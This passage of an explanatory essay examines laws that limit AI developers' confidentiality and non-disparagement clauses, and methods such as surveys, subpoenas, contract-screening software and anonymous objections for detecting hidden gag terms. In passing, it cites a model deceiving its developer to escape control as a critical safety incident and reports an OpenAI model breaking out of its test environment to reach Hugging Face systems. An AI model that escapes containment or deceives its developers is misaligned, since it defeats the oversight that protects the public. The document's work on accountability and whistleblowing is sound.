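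California law offers another way to attack overly broad secrecy terms. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful profession. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeal court held that confidentiality terms can be so broad that they amount to a ban on competing (Greenberg Traurig, 2020). Brown's terms would have kept him from ever working in his field again. *Overly Broad Employee Confidentiality Provisions Violated California Law* (Deschenaux, 2020) reports that the court ruled that an arbitrator had exceeded his power by enforcing them. This ruling matters if the researcher's agreement sends disputes to arbitration, because courts rarely disturb an arbitrator's award.

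Courts have long enforced ordinary confidentiality agreements despite section 16600, as Littler points out, and a promise not to criticise one company doesn't usually stop anyone from earning a living. But it might if the researcher took a job evaluating AI models, because she could hardly publish honest results while leaving out her former employer's failures. No court is known to have applied section 16600 to such a case, but the argument seems at least plausible.

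### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is the first American statute to restrict what an AI developer may put in such a contract. Its whistleblower section, in force since January 2026, bars a "frontier developer" from making contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's other safety duties. According to the text on FindLaw, it also forbids contracts that block reports protected by California's general whistleblower statute, which covers suspected violations of any law.

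Frontier developers are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One such incident, according to the National Law Review, is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An engineer who builds products or a lawyer who drafts the exit papers may not qualify, although summaries such as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) refer to employees in general. The researcher in the example qualifies, at least while she works there. The section doesn't expressly mention former employees, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an agreement she signs a month after leaving.

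SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this would have had trouble showing that it threatened harm on that scale.

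She might do better to rely on the law's safety duties. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the skipped test was in that framework, skipping it was a violation, and she could report it without showing that anyone was likely to die. Developers' public safety promises were once voluntary, but the law now makes them enforceable. This also strengthens her argument under section 178, because judges look to legislation for evidence of public policy.

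SB 53 also indirectly limits the secrecy clause. A contract that prevents her from making a protected report itself violates state law, and she may report such violations to a government agency. She can therefore show the agreement to the attorney general even though it forbids her to mention it. The company can still stop her from showing it to a journalist. For New York, the table lists the state's general whistleblower law.

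| Law | Position in 2026 | What a person may report | Whom she may tell | Does it protect speech to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January | Catastrophic risk, or a violation of law | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company; government agencies for other violations | No |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | In force | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | No |
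| EU, whistleblower directive | Applied to the AI Act since August | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or an authority | Yes, on conditions |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | A violation of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | The employer or federal government | No |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives frontier developers safety and reporting duties much like those in SB 53, but it has no whistleblower section. Employees there have to rely on section 740, which also protects former staff and contractors and has a test of danger far easier to meet than California's. Section 740 prohibits retaliation but does not directly ban gag clauses. A company that sued a former employee over a report to a regulator might be retaliating, and a court would probably also refuse to enforce the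 gag clause on public-policy grounds.

European law gives the most help. The EU's AI Act extended the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers former workers and expressly provides that no agreement can waive the rights it grants. Someone who reasonably believed that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a secrecy term. She can go to the public if she has reported to an authority and it failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or that an authority would not deal with the breach properly.

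This could also release her from the secrecy clause if she had to mention the clause to reveal the breach, for instance because the company had used the agreement to hide a safety failure. The breach must be of European law, but many serious safety failures would qualify because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher in the company's Dublin office could use these rights in an Irish court, but one who had only ever worked in San Francisco would struggle to persuade a Californian judge to apply them.

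Senator Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. None of the three was law in late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called the defence bill the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

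Grassley's bill would protect the employee who foresaw the breakout from the test environment, provided she reasonably believed that it posed a substantial and specific danger. Employees could not waive the bill's rights by contract, and employers could not force these disputes into arbitration under an agreement made beforehand. As in California, a secrecy clause could not stop her from reporting to the government, but it could still stop her from giving a newspaper interview. A reason for this limit is that an official can check a report about a dangerous model without publishing instructions for misusing it, whereas a public disclosure can't be taken back. That reason does not apply to disclosing that someone has signed a ban on criticism, because this gives an attacker nothing useful.

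### What remains after a term falls

A court that strikes out one promise usually keeps the others. Most severance agreements contain a severability clause that says this, and California's Civil Code has a similar default rule for contracts with both lawful and unlawful purposes. The researcher might therefore defeat the secrecy clause and still be bound to lifelong silence about the company's products. Outsiders would still benefit, because she could tell a journalist that a contract prevents her from commenting.

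A drawback of severability is that a company risks little by drafting a term far wider than the law allows if the worst a judge will do is trim it. Section 43J in Britain trims terms in this way, but California judges can be stricter. In *Armendariz*, the court refused to save the employer's agreement by cutting out its bad parts, because there were several and together they suggested a deliberate attempt to gain an unfair advantage.

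The company may also argue that the researcher should return the $60,000 if it paid mainly for her silence and her promise to stay silent proves unenforceable. She would reply that the company also paid for the release of her legal claims, which it still has. That is a good reply, but she can't be sure a judge will accept it, and the risk of having to repay may be enough to keep her quiet.

### Void clauses that still silence people

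An unenforceable clause can still keep people silent. *McLaren Macomb* describes an earlier case in which an employee of a distribution company had promised not to help anyone bring claims against it. When an investigator from the Board contacted him, he refused to cooperate because he was afraid of losing his severance pay and being sued. The Board later found the clause unlawful, but the investigation had already lost him as a witness.

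Research on non-compete clauses suggests that people often obey terms a court wouldn't enforce. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed more than 11,000 American workers and found that the clauses were about as common in states whose courts won't enforce them as in states whose courts will. In both groups of states, workers who had turned down a job with a competitor often gave the clause as a reason. A promise not to criticise differs from a promise not to compete, and people may misremember why they declined a job. But a worker with a non-compete can at least ask friends whether it is valid, while a self-concealing restriction forbids her to discuss it with them and lets her ask only her lawyer.

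Testing the clause is also likely to cost her more than she gains. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a defence would cost $150,000, and the company claims $500,000. American courts usually leave each side to pay its own lawyers, so her expected cost of speaking is $150,000 plus a tenth of $500,000, or $200,000. Most of the benefit of a win would go to other people with the same clause, but if she wins in private arbitration, they may never hear about it.

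A doubtful clause can even silence people who never signed it. Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, had promised Brown & Williamson not to make statements that might "reflect negatively" on the company or its products. Garfield recounts that CBS cancelled an interview with him in 1995 because it feared the company would sue the network for interfering with this contract. CBS broadcast the interview only after other news organisations had published his accusations. Lawyers debated at length whether CBS could be liable, but paid much less attention to whether the contract was valid.

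SB 53 deals with this problem more directly than most laws. If an employee wins a claim under its whistleblower section, the court can make the developer pay her lawyers. When she asks for a temporary order against the company, the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues as well as the harm to her. Developers also have to tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices posted at work or in writing at least once a year. Neither method reliably reaches someone who signed an agreement and left before the notices began.

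## How regulators and the public can test an AI developer for hidden restrictions

A person who has signed a hidden restriction may have good legal arguments against it, but outsiders can't support her until they know it exists. Public-records requests don't cover private companies, canaries need volunteers, and the SEC's examiners don't inspect AI developers. Several other methods could expose hidden restrictions without anyone leaking a contract, though hardly anyone has yet used them for this.

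### Questionnaires and scorecards

The easiest method, open to anyone, is to ask the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, surveys the leading developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) scorecard and publishes their answers. One question is whether any contract that staff sign on joining, on leaving or to settle a dispute includes a ban on criticism or a confidentiality clause that might discourage them, then or later, from revealing worries about AI safety. A company can answer that it has no such clauses, that its clauses limit only public disclosure, that it has a written policy never to enforce them against safety disclosures, or that it enforces them.

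OpenAI chose the second answer in July 2026, as it had in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the previous December. It added that it had no non-disparagement clauses except where someone had entered a mutual agreement with the company. So the exception it announced in May 2024 still existed two years later. In its answer, OpenAI didn't say how many people have such agreements or whether they may mention them.

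Google DeepMind also answered in December 2025 that its clauses limited only public disclosure. It thus acknowledged a restriction on public speech almost a year before the Washington Post reported the lifetime ban on criticism. Nobody seems to have followed this up, perhaps because the answer fit ordinary confidentiality equally well. The survey had no questions about the clauses' wording or duration.

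Anthropic answered that December that it included no such restrictions. This is hard to take literally, because the question also covers confidentiality clauses, and AI developers ordinarily forbid staff to publish internal test results. Anthropic may have read the question as covering only bans on raising concerns. OpenAI read it more broadly, so its answer looks worse. Separate questions about criticism and confidential information would fix this. The survey also needs a question about whether signatories may disclose the agreement, because a company can currently answer truthfully without revealing a self-concealing restriction.

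The institute also scores each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10. The July 2026 results for the five highest-scoring companies include two items that bear directly on gag clauses:

| Company | States that gag clauses can't block safety whistleblowing | Protects responsible disclosure to the media | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 0 | 5.7 |
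| Google | 9 | 10 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Google's scores of 9 and 10 are difficult to reconcile with contracts that banned criticism for life. The institute based the scores on what Google told it about its policy, and nobody checked those answers against a contract. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, months before the DeepMind protest. It did know about Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams, and noted in its report that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines the company's reasonable policy scores.

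A questionnaire only works if companies answer it. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index (xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) did not return the survey. Z.ai returned it but skipped the whistleblowing section. Google DeepMind also skipped that section, reporting no changes since the year before.

Scorecards may still put some pressure on companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy as of that July. It did so only after the press exposed its exit terms. By July 2026 Anthropic had published one as well. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned for companies to publish these policies, and it gave OpenAI's its top rating. The Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI's policy slightly below Google's, which the public can't read in full. That gap is too small to matter, but it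 shows how much a ranking can depend on whether the scorer credits private assurances.

### A signed statement with liability

A false survey answer carries little legal risk. A regulator, large investor or major customer could instead ask for a statement signed by a senior executive, with a penalty if it is untrue. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An investor or customer could write the statement into its contract with the developer and sue if it proved false. California's SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, though a company would dispute whether its severance terms are part of managing that risk.

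The statement's value depends on its wording. An invented version might run:

> Since 1 January 2019, neither the Company nor anyone acting for it has asked any person to accept a term, written or oral, that restricts criticism of the Company or disclosure of the term itself, except as listed below. The list gives the wording of every such term and the number of people it still binds. It includes terms in mutual, individually negotiated and expired agreements. The Company has told each of those people in writing that they may disclose the term.

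The statement leaves out the word "standard" because OpenAI's promise in May 2024 covered its standard exit documents but not mutual agreements. It covers anyone acting for the company because OpenAI's condition on vested equity was in the documents of a separate holding company. It uses the word "asked" because a clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it.

The last sentence makes the rest easier to check, because once the company has told signatories they may speak, any of them can contradict the list in public. A person the company leaves off the list gets no such letter, but she would know the published statement was false and could tell a regulator.

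An executive could weaken the statement by adding "to the best of my knowledge" without checking. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about an equity provision in documents that carried his signature, so the statement should also describe the search behind it. A company could fairly object that exact numbers might identify people, for example if only one founder left that year, but reporting "fewer than five" would mostly solve this.

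### Compulsory production of contracts

Some regulators can demand the contracts themselves. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can require a developer to provide documents and any other information the office needs to assess whether the developer complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or giving a misleading answer.

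The AI Office would have to explain why it needs employment contracts to assess compliance. It could cite the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the company's other documents contradict that policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed its safety chapter, and Meta declined. A company might reply that a severance agreement signed in San Francisco is outside the EU's jurisdiction, and no court has ruled on that question.

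California's attorney general can subpoena documents to investigate possible violations of state law, including SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected reports. He doesn't have to prove a violation first, but the documents must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry. SB 53 doesn't require developers to file their employment contracts with the state, so his office would have to decide to seek them.

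The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is probably the federal body best placed to survey the whole industry. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect any of them of wrongdoing. It used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. The FTC generally needs approval from the White House budget office to send identical questions to ten or more companies, but there are few enough frontier developers to stay below that number. It usually publishes combined findings, so the public might learn how many developers use self-concealing terms but not which ones.

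The National Labor Relations Board can subpoena contracts too, but only after somebody files a charge. Anyone may file one, including a person who never worked for the company, but normally only within six months of the conduct. The SEC would need a possible securities violation to investigate. A congressional committee can also issue subpoenas, but Senator Grassley's 2024 letter to OpenAI was only a request.

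A company could comply with a narrow demand and still withhold relevant documents. If a regulator asks for "severance templates", the company can leave out side letters, share-plan rules and anything it negotiated individually. A better demand would cover every document that anyone had to sign to receive or keep money, shares or access. The regulator could then compare the documents with the company's accounts. If the company paid severance to 140 people and produced 131 agreements, it would have to explain the other nine. This check would still miss a threat made only in conversation.

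Private reviewers could do some of this work with the company's consent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) examines how an outside firm could check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Anthropic's policy includes its promise about non-disparagement clauses, so a reviewer checking the whole policy ought to read the company's exit agreements. But in the cheapest version the paper describes, the reviewer sees only sources such as public documents and organisation charts, which would not show exit terms. More ambitious versions add internal records and staff interviews.

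Employees may censor themselves in interviews if their employer is paying the reviewer, but Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Homewood and colleagues also suggest showing employees a lightly redacted version of the findings under an NDA. That may be sensible for security flaws, but it would be self-defeating for findings about secret contracts.

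In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered using interviews to catch a state that hides AI development. They expected the results to depend on how well accomplices can lie. Gag clauses are easier to detect this way because most of the people who know about them don't want to protect them. Baker and colleagues also note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A company's refusal to share its contracts is weaker evidence, since the company may be protecting its employees' privacy, but a refusal should at least prompt a formal demand.

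### Software that reads contracts

A regulator that wins access to an AI developer's documents could receive thousands of them. Koreeda and Manning's *ContractNLI* collection includes a test for terms that keep an agreement's existence secret. Their best model in 2021 judged about 87 per cent of cases correctly across all 17 statements in the collection. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

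*contract_nli_confidentiality_of_agreement*, a version of the test from Stanford's Hazy Research group, has only 90 examples. A model that got 81 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 82 to 95 per cent. The test also gives the same negative label to a contract that expressly lets signatories mention the contract and to one that doesn't address the matter. A regulator would want to tell these apart, because only the first gives a signatory clear permission to speak.

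More seriously, this test would miss OpenAI's exit agreement, which hid its ban on criticism by keeping only the agreement's "terms" secret. The software would need to check whether the document restricts criticism, whether the secrecy clause covers that restriction, and whether any exception lets the signatory reveal it. These provisions may be pages apart or in different documents. Researchers would also have to test the software on employment documents, which Koreeda and Manning excluded.

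Suppose a regulator has 10,000 agreements, 300 of which are self-concealing. Software that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 755 documents, 270 of them correctly. Lawyers could read 755 documents fairly quickly, but they would miss the other 30 self-concealing agreements, which are likely to be the oddly worded ones that senior people negotiated for themselves. A company that knew which phrases the software looked for could also word its agreements to avoid them.

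Members of the public could try the software on the executives' contracts that listed companies file with the SEC, and an employee could use it on her own papers. She should run it on her own computer because uploading a confidential agreement to a chatbot may breach the agreement, particularly if her former employer operates the chatbot.

### Anonymous surveys of staff

Researchers who can't get the contracts can ask the people who signed them. The Future of Life Institute already treats an anonymised staff survey as good practice if at least 70 per cent agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey measures fear in general, though, and a company that runs its own will usually leave out former employees. An independent group could find most of them through professional networking sites, a method similar to the one used for the OpenAI canaries list.

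If someone is under a ban on criticism that they may not disclose, truthfully answering "yes" when asked about it breaks their promise of secrecy. Randomised response, a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, avoids this problem by adding chance to each answer. In one version, every participant flips a coin in private before answering whether they are under such a ban. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody else sees the coin, so a "yes" doesn't show that the participant is under a ban.

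If *p* is the share of people under such a ban, the expected share of "yes" answers is ½ + ½*p*. If 200 former employees take part and 130 of them, or 65 per cent, answer "yes", then *p* is 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 30 per cent, which suggests that about 60 of them are bound. Given that figure, the chance that any one participant is bound is 30 per cent before her answer is known, and 0.3/0.65, or about 46 per cent, if she answers "yes". Her former employer would still be more likely wrong than right if it accused her of being a signatory who had talked.

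The protection makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be from 17 to 43 per cent. With direct questions and honest answers, the margin would be about 6 points. The method can therefore distinguish a routine practice from a rare one, but it can't find three people with mutual agreements. Researchers also mustn't repeat the question with fresh coin flips, because the pattern of answers could expose who is bound. A bound person would answer "yes" every time, while a free person would answer "yes" five times in a row only once in 32.

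Some people who are free to speak will get heads and still refuse to answer "yes" as instructed, because it looks like a confession. If a tenth of those who got heads answered "no", a true share of 30 per cent would show up as 20 per cent. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2018 that the method can produce lower estimates than asking directly.

A company could defeat the survey by forbidding former staff to take part in such research, although that clause would attract attention. It could also argue that a randomised "yes" is an indirect disclosure, which OpenAI's clause banned. No court appears to have considered the question. The argument seems weak when half of all participants would answer "yes" even if no agreement existed, but a cautious signatory might not want to be the first to test it in court.

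### Traces in employer reviews

Gag clauses may also have detectable effects on what employees write online. In 2019 and 2020, laws took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr compared how reviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers anonymously, changed in those states with how they changed elsewhere.

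After the laws took effect, average ratings fell by about 5 per cent relative to other states, and mentions of harassment rose by roughly a fifth. This suggests the agreements had made employers look better than they were. The reviews were already anonymous, so people had apparently been holding back even when their employer would have struggled to identify them.

The laws came during the #MeToo movement, when people were already talking more about harassment. Comparing states controls for a national trend, but not for a change in attitudes that was stronger in the three states that chose to legislate. People who write reviews are also not typical employees. The laws concerned unlawful conduct, so the result may not apply to an engineer's doubts about a safety test.

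OpenAI probably has too few reviews for the same method to show whether ratings changed after May 2024, when it released former staff from their non-disparagement obligations. A 5 per cent fall from 3.5 stars is less than a fifth of a star. If individual ratings typically vary by 1.3 stars, a researcher would need about 800 reviews from before the release and 800 from after it to have a good chance of detecting that change. The company could also distort the comparison by encouraging contented employees to post. And 2024 was an eventful year at OpenAI, so ratings might have fallen for reasons unrelated to the contracts. The method is better suited to judging a law that affects thousands of employers than to investigating one of them.

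### Statements that staff can contradict

Under Paul Christiano's idea of "underlined statements", employees could correct their employer directly by anonymously attaching public objections to such statements. A METR employee recommended the idea in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* with safety promises in mind, but it would also suit a claim such as "nobody is banned from criticizing us and from disclosing the ban", provided former employees could object as well.

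One honest objector is enough to cast doubt on such a claim. Suppose 60 people are under a hidden ban and each has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. If only five people are bound, it falls to about 23 per cent. The system would expose a routine exit agreement much more reliably than a handful of negotiated ones, and a long silence would be fairly good evidence that no routine agreement existed.

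An anonymous objection system only works if people trust the anonymity, so the company shouldn't run it. An outside body could accept objections only from current and former staff by using a "ring signature", a method cryptographers have had since 2001, which proves that someone on a list wrote a message without revealing who. But the signature can't hide identifying details in the objection itself. A detailed comment about a meeting of four people would narrow the possible writers to four. An objection about a contract is safer because the writer can cite the version of the document, which many people may have signed.

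A disgruntled employee could post a false objection, and the company would need a way to reply. If the objection is to a claim about contracts, the natural reply is to publish the contract template. A company could most easily defeat the system by not adopting it, or by underlining only claims that nobody doubts. Outsiders would have to press the company to underline particular claims and notice which ones it did not.

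### What would bring in more tips

All of these methods would work better with a steady supply of tips. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what leads people to report. They drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded dozens of details about each.

At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to someone outside it. At least 77 per cent reported while they still worked there. This timing makes exit agreements harder to detect, because OpenAI's staff typically saw theirs only when they resigned, and some had seven days to sign. A regulator that wants to hear about exit terms has to reach people in that week. Beri and Baker recommend an advice service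 for potential whistleblowers, which a departing researcher could use to ask about a document before promising not to mention it.

Retaliation followed in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. At least 13 of the 30 people had feared it, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Fear of legal consequences is recorded in only five cases, but the researchers couldn't determine whether it was present in another 13, so the low count is weak evidence that gag clauses matter less than other pressures. More importantly, the sample includes only people who spoke, not those whom a contract silenced, so the study can't measure how well gag clauses work.

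The same bias affects the finding that only four people sought anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, which the European AI Office has offered through an encrypted channel since November 2025. They also favour rewards at least as large as the SEC's, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of penalties, because AI researchers may be giving up very lucrative careers. At least 87 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive and only 27 per cent a financial one, but just four had used a process that could have paid them.

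The advice on staffing may matter as much as the money. Critics of the SEC's programme say it has only 30 to 50 people to handle its tips. An AI whistleblower office would receive far fewer tips, but someone who has risked a lawsuit to send in her contract needs the office to read it while the company is still giving the same contract to her colleagues.
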